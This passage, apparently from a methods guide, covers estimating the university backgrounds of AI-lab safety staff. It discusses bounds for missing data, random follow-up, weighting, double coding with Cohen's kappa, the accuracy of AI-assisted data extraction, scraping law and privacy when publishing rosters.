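The same test is useful for published figures. In the Hoover Institution's 2026 update on DeepSeek, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had all-Chinese careers. The other 85 of the 356 authors had no known affiliation. The share among all 356 would be 41% if none of those 85 had an all-Chinese career, and 65% if all of them did.

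| | Known authors only | All authors, widest limits |
|---|---|---|
| All-Chinese career, 2025 | 55% | 50% to 60% |
| All-Chinese career, 2026 | 54% | 41% to 65% |
| Any American affiliation, 2025 | 24% | 22% to 32% |
| Any American affiliation, 2026 | 30% | 22% to 46% |

The 2025 limits are much narrower because Zegart and Johnston had affiliations for 201 of 223 authors. The Hoover Institution describes the all-Chinese share as "down slightly", from 55.2% to 53.5%. That is true of authors with known affiliations, but among all authors the share could have fallen a lot or risen. The apparent growth in American ties is uncertain for the same reason.

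The claim that more than half of DeepSeek's authors never had an affiliation outside China is better supported. It would be true of the whole pool if at least 34 of the 85 unknowns (40%) had only Chinese affiliations. That seems likely if most of the 85 are junior, like the authors without a known institution in 2025, because junior researchers have had less time to work abroad. The real share would then probably be in the upper half of the range.

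These limits treat the recorded affiliations as correct, so errors in OpenAlex's author profiles make the true range somewhat wider.

### Tracing a random sample of the unknowns

The most reliable way to narrow the limits is to find out where some of the unknowns studied. An estimator may not have time to trace all 20 people in the example, but could pick ten at random and search for them intensively. The estimator could try former names and other spellings, check dissertation catalogues in several countries and look for old research group pages.

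Suppose the estimator traces all ten and finds that two trained at University A. That is 20% of the sample, so about four of the 20 unknowns probably trained there. University A's estimated share of the 100 people seen is (24 + 4) ÷ 100, or 28%.

The search also narrows the range of possible shares from 24%–44% to 26%–36%, because 26 people are now known to have trained at University A and ten are still unknown. Since the ten people traced were a random sample, we can use them to estimate how many of the remaining ten trained there. This gives a confidence interval of about 26% to 33% for the overall share.

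The ten people have to be chosen at random. If the estimator picks those who look easiest to find, those ten will probably resemble the 80 already traced, and the people with the least public information will stay unknown. The estimator should draw the names before starting and keep those ten even if some are hard to trace.

*The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) traces this approach to 1946 work by the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states that had about 53,000 respondents but response rates of only 27% and 39%. The researchers then sampled 1,300 nonrespondents and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire. More than 90% answered, and combining the two samples removed nearly all of the bias.

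Some intensive searches will still fail. In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) apply worst-case limits only to the people whom the follow-up misses. Suppose the searches succeed for eight of the ten people and show that two trained at University A. The other two may or may not have trained there, so the total is between two and four of the ten, which implies between four and eight of the 20 unknowns. The estimated share is then 28% to 32%, before allowing for sampling error. The range narrows from 20 points to four because the searches failed for only 20% of a sample that represents 20% of the roster.

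To estimate the share from a single university, University A, the estimator only needs to know whether each unknown person studied there. If University A has a complete catalogue of dissertations, searching it for all 20 names could settle its share under the completed-doctorate rule, except for people who changed their names or use aliases. Using the result in a ranking would be unfair unless the estimator also searched other universities' catalogues in the same way.

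Neither method covers the 12 people who appear on no list, because the estimator gives only their number, not their names. If 28 of the 100 listed people trained at University A, its share of all 112 is between 25%, if none of the 12 trained there, and 36%, if all of them did. If 20% of the 12 trained there, the same rate as among the unknowns in the follow-up, the share is about 27%.

### Weighting by lab, seniority and role

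Weighting takes less work than tracing more people. When education is harder to find for some groups, weighting corrects for this by counting the people in those groups whose education is known more heavily. The most useful ways to group safety staff are by lab, because profiles and team pages may be better at one company than another; by seniority, because new graduates have fewer public records; and by role, because engineers publish less.

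Suppose the 100 people seen divide by role as follows:

| | People seen | Education known | From University A | Share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 69 | 60 | 21 | 35% |
| Engineers | 31 | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The estimator found the education of 87% of researchers but only 65% of engineers, so the unweighted 30% overrepresents researchers. Applying each group's share to all its members gives (35% × 69 researchers) + (15% × 31 engineers), or about 29 people out of 100. This counts each engineer whose education is known as about 1.6 people.

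The correction is larger if it also covers the unseen staff. At a lab with 72 researchers and 64 engineers, the weighted share would be 26%. But this weighting requires an estimate of how many people are in each role, which labs don't publish. Capture–recapture by role can provide that estimate, subject to the method's assumptions.

Weighting can correct for having too few people from a group, such as engineers, but only if those with known education have similar educational backgrounds to the rest of the group. If many of the engineers with blank profiles never went to college, applying the 15% to them would overstate University A's share. If graduates of a famous university are more likely to list their degrees than other engineers in the same role, the weighted estimate would still overstate that university's share.

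Using too many groups also makes the estimate unreliable. Three labs, three levels of seniority and two roles make 18 groups, each with an average of between four and five people whose university is known. If only one person in a group of eight has a known university, that person counts eight times, and changing their university would move eight points of the roster from one university to another. If nobody's university is known in a group, there is no one to weight. The estimator should combine small groups, even though this makes the people in them less alike.

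Weights calculated for the whole roster can give impossible results when applied to one lab. Suppose the estimator knows the education of all 20 safety staff at a lab. Five of its ten researchers and one of its ten engineers trained at University A, so University A's share is 30%. The roster-wide weights, which count engineers more heavily, would give 27%. Horowitz and Manski show that survey weights can produce impossible answers in the same way. The estimator should therefore calculate new weights for each group under study.

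Before accepting a weighted share, the estimator should work out what it implies about the people with missing data. In the employment survey, the official weights raised the share with jobs from 78% to about 80%. Horowitz and Manski calculated that the weighted figure implied 87% employment among the people who hadn't answered. Other research had found lower employment among people who dropped out of the survey, so the weights may well have moved the estimate the wrong way.

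For University A, the weighted share of 29% implies that about five of the 20 unknowns trained there, and the random follow-up suggested four. With only ten people traced, the two results are consistent, but finding seven would have been strong evidence that the weights were wrong.

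## Checking the records and publishing the result

The estimator can correct for missing people only by knowing exactly who is missing. If a blank cell can mean that someone has no doctorate, that a search failed or that nobody has searched yet, the estimator can't count the unknowns. A coding sheet, a spreadsheet with fixed rules for each entry, avoids this problem and lets a second person repeat the work.

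### The coding sheet

The sheet has one row per person. Each fact needs its own source and date, because someone's job and degree usually come from different records. Here is part of the row for an invented employee, turned on its side:

| Field | Entry | Source | Date of source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Google DeepMind | Author list of a paper | September 2026 | Medium |
| Safety paper | Yes | Same paper | September 2026 | High |
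| Named safety team | Unknown | No team page found | – | – |
| Doctorate | University A | Dissertation | 2022 | High |
| First degree | University B | Third-party biography | 2023 | Low |
| Postdoc | Unknown | No CV found after two searches | – | – |

The estimator can grade confidence in each entry by its source, using the same ranking of trusted sources that they already use to settle conflicts. Low-confidence entries should stay in the sheet, because the estimator can calculate a university's share with and without them.

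*The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) is a good published model. To study industry's ties to research on language processing, the team chose one author at random from each paper at a major 2022 conference. Five team members searched for the CVs of 701 people, and the paper includes their instructions in an appendix.

The most useful instruction covers when to write "No" and when to write "Unknown". A professor with 20 years' experience whose website lists no grants gets "Unknown", because they have probably won some and not listed them. A graduate student with a full CV and no grants gets "No". On a safety roster, someone whose detailed CV goes straight from a bachelor's degree to a job gets "No" for a doctorate, while someone whose LinkedIn page lists only jobs gets "Unknown".

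Annotators following the guide identified each person by searching for the name with "nlp", the field's abbreviation, and comparing the publications on any likely website with the paper they had started from. If that failed, they searched for the name with the institution. Abdalla and colleagues still couldn't confidently assign a doctorate year, or establish that there was none, for 185 of the 681 people in the final sample (27%). All of these people had published a paper, so a roster that includes engineers who don't publish could easily have more unknowns.

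### Double coding and Cohen's kappa

In double coding, two people fill in the same rows without seeing each other's answers. Abdalla and colleagues had an extra annotator repeat 20 rows. The entries matched for the doctorate year in 15 rows and for the current company in 17. In most disagreements, one annotator had found an answer and the other had written "Unknown". The second coder should therefore repeat the search as well as read the first coder's sources.

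Twenty rows are too few to measure agreement precisely. If 15 of the 20 match, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 51% to 91%. A roster of 100 people is small enough to code twice in full.

The percentage of matching entries can also be misleading, because two coders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

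kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 30 of 100 people as graduates of University A and agree on 90 of the 100:

| | Coder 2: University A | Coder 2: not University A |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: University A** | 25 | 5 |
| **Coder 1: not University A** | 5 | 65 |

If the coders had assigned their 30 marks at random, both would choose University A for 30% × 30%, or 9%, of people, and "not University A" for 70% × 70%, or 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

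Kappa matters most for universities with few graduates at a lab. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 people as graduates of University B, but don't mark any of the same people. They still agree on 90 people, because both left them unmarked. Kappa is only about −0.05, because they don't agree on any of the graduates.

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Two reviewers judged 507 findings that an AI agent had collected about ten medical researchers. They agreed on 88% of the decisions to keep or reject a finding, but kappa was only 0.43 because both reviewers kept most of the findings. A kappa of 0.43 counts as "moderate" and 0.76 as "substantial" under a common convention, though its cut-offs are arbitrary.

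Both coders in the University A example would report a share of 30%, so comparing their totals would not reveal that they disagree about ten people. A third person should settle those cases. If the 90 matching entries are right, the true share is between 25% and 35%. The matching entries can be wrong too, for example if both coders relied on a database profile that merged two researchers.

### Using AI models to fill in the sheet

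AI models are good at copying facts from a biography that someone has already found. In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same online biographies of 197 Chinese officials that trained research assistants had used. The best model scored 7.7 percentage points higher than the assistants on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, largely because the assistants had overlooked some jobs. The model cost about $0.13 per official, compared with an estimated $6.25 if a person did the work.

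Searching the web adds errors. When AI agents compiled biographies of 398 politicians in the United States and other wealthy countries, about 9% to 10% of their claims failed a check against the sources, though the agents found many more facts than Wikipedia's pages contained. Zhu and colleagues list mixed-up identities, wrong institutions and wrong dates among the common errors in this kind of work. The first two can directly change a university's share. The error rate may be higher for lab staff, because politicians are usually better documented.

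The agent that Arvan and colleagues tested did better on careers than on links to profiles. Both reviewers kept 89 of its 92 career entries (97%), sometimes after editing them, but only 80 of its 93 links (86%). Nearly half of all rejected findings had a weak source, a broken link or no source. The agent couldn't search LinkedIn or Google Scholar. Reviewing its work took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, while staff estimated that compiling each record by hand took about 15 hours.

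*DataParasite Enables Scalable and Repurposable Online Data Curation* (2026) covers a task even closer to this one, collecting the hiring histories of university faculty. It reports high accuracy at roughly a tenth of the cost of manual work.

An AI model's answer is much less reliable without a source. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared facts that a model generated about 1,527 philosophers with two reference databases. It found no support in either database for 40% of the answers about citizenship and 90% of those about who had influenced whom. Some of these answers may have been true but missing from both databases. An estimator should still reject any AI-generated entry without a source that a person can open.

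Models also sometimes guess when they should enter "unknown". *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) found that when a study reported a fact, models were more likely to extract it wrongly than to mark it as missing. The best model agreed with the human coder 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Newer models are probably more accurate, but a wrong university does more harm than a false "unknown", because nobody will recheck an entry that looks complete.

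Running a model several times can expose unstable answers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) ran seven models five times each to extract measurements from research articles. About 19% of the answers changed between right and wrong, and 4% were wrong every time. Repeated runs would catch many of the answers that changed, but none of those that were always wrong.

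AI models are less reliable at finding the staff in the first place. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) tested searches for people who met several criteria. The best of four systems scored about 70 out of 100 for relevance, and the general-purpose agent Claude Code scored 54. The company that makes the top-scoring system co-wrote the test, so the ranking may be biased.

A person should check these fields for everyone on the roster:

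- whether all the sources describe the same person
- whether the job meets the rule for safety staff
- whether the person completed the doctorate
- whether the person worked at the lab on the date of the count
- every "none" and every "unknown"

For simpler fields, such as the year of a degree on a CV, checking a random sample is probably enough.

### Scraping and data protection

Scraping, or copying web pages automatically, would be a quick way to collect LinkedIn profiles, but it carries legal risks that US courts have only partly clarified. The best-known case began in 2017, when LinkedIn told the data company hiQ Labs to stop scraping and hiQ sued. Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, explains that an appeals court accepted that hiQ had a serious argument that scraping public profiles was lawful under the main federal law against hacking.

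hiQ did worse on contract law. According to National Law Review's *LinkedIn’s Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*, a court ruled in November 2022 that LinkedIn could enforce its user agreement's bans on scraping and fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to delete its LinkedIn data. The settlement set no precedent.

The case against Proxycurl, which sold LinkedIn data, resolved even less. LinkedIn sued in January 2025, and Proxycurl closed that July. Nubela's *Proxycurl Shuts Down* (2025) says that the company couldn't recover its legal costs even if it won, and that LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, had almost unlimited money to fight. Social Media Today reported that the resulting injunction required Proxycurl to delete data it had obtained without authorisation. Smalley's *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (2026)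 reports that a third company, ProAPIs, accepted similar terms in September 2026.

A lawyer whose firm once represented hiQ told Bloomberg that websites have a stronger case when they can prove a scraper got past a login. In Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn’s War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter* (2025), the same lawyer said it was unresolved whether LinkedIn's rules bind account holders who are logged out.

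These cases involved companies collecting data on a large scale, so they don't establish what a researcher with a list of 100 names may do. Looking up each person by hand is safer than running a script or an AI agent from a logged-in account. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn implements restrictions on personal data access*, reported on 30 November that LinkedIn was also restricting one of its own export tools, so users would no longer be able to download their connections' current employers.

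In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply even to information that anyone can see. The French regulator fined KASPR, a company that sold contact details from LinkedIn and other sites, €240,000 in December 2024. CNIL's *Data scraping* (2024) lists four failings:

- KASPR collected contact details that users had chosen to show only to their connections.
- It restarted a five-year storage period whenever someone changed jobs.
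- It told nobody about the collection for four years, then sent notices only in English.
- It gave vague answers when people asked where it had found their details.

The regulator treated it as lawful to collect details that users had made visible to everyone, but KASPR still had to limit how long it kept them. CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026) records that the company deleted its whole database and stopped collecting from LinkedIn. The decision concerned a commercial database of about 160 million contacts, so it doesn't settle the rules for a small research project. But it suggests sensible habits for a roster, such as collecting only the contact details needed to notify people, recording every source and setting a date to delete the names.

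### Should the estimator publish the names?

Publishing the names lets readers find mistakes, like the duplicate entry a reader spotted in McAleese's public data. A named list would also show whether two estimates differ because they include different people or record different universities.

A list of safety staff can cause harm even if every fact in it is already public. It would save time for anyone who wanted to harass people with access to a lab's models or send them convincing fake emails. It might reveal a hire that the lab hadn't announced. An error, such as saying that someone never finished a doctorate, could embarrass that person.

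A table with one row per person can still identify people after the names are removed. A row that gives Anthropic as the employer and a Harvard doctorate in systems biology would point to Trenton Bricken.

| Option | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | The arithmetic | Nobody can find a wrong person or university |
| Totals with small groups withheld | The arithmetic for larger groups | Many universities disappear from the results |
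| Named sheet on request | Individual entries, for approved reviewers | The estimator decides who gets access |
| Corrections from the people listed | Each person's own entry | Few people reply, and some withdraw |

Abdalla and colleagues withheld groups of fewer than five people, a threshold they took from health research. This works only if readers can't recover the missing number by subtraction. Suppose a lab has 40 safety staff: 14 from University A, nine from B, six from C, three from D and eight unknown. If the estimator hides only D's figure, anyone can subtract the others from 40 and get three. Combining C and D into "other universities" avoids this. Frequent updates can also reveal where someone trained, because a university's total might fall by one just after a reported departure.

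Asking people to correct their own entries is fair to them, but you probably won't find many mistakes that way. To comply with the GDPR, Abdalla and colleagues emailed everyone in their sample. Six people sent a CV and nine withdrew. The team also removed 11 people it couldn't reach. Arvan and colleagues report that only 11.9% of researchers in their programme answered requests for information.

Withdrawals can change the result on a small roster. If 30 of 100 staff trained at University A and three of those 30 withdraw, dropping them lowers the university's share from 30% to 28% (27 of 97). The estimator should delete their details but still count them as unknowns. People who can't be reached should also stay in the count.

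The best compromise is to publish totals with small groups combined, and to show the sheet with names only to a few independent reviewers who agree to keep it private. Reviewers could recode a random sample and publish the number of errors. Whoever makes the estimate should contact the people listed before publication, when corrections can still change the result. Abdalla and colleagues planned to delete their file of names six months after publication. A similar deadline for a safety roster would give reviewers time to check the list without keeping it indefinitely.

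### What a published estimate must state

A percentage means little without the choices and gaps behind it. An estimate for University A might include the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | Staff employed on 1 December 2026 |
| Labs | One named lab; no pooling with others |
| Definitions | Members of named safety teams or recent authors of safety papers; completed doctorates only; all staff in the denominator |
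| Sources | Papers, team announcements, profiles and dissertations, with search dates |
| Number found | 100 people, 24 of them with a doctorate from University A |
| Number unknown | 20 people, including two who withdrew |
| Limits | 24% to 44% of the people found; 21% to 50% if another 12 staff are missing from the roster |
| Known errors | A check of 50 random rows found two wrong universities; engineers are probably underrepresented |

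The estimator should also publish the coding rules and the kappa for each important field, and state which fields an AI model filled in. If someone finds a mistake later, the corrected version needs a new date and a note of how much the share changed.
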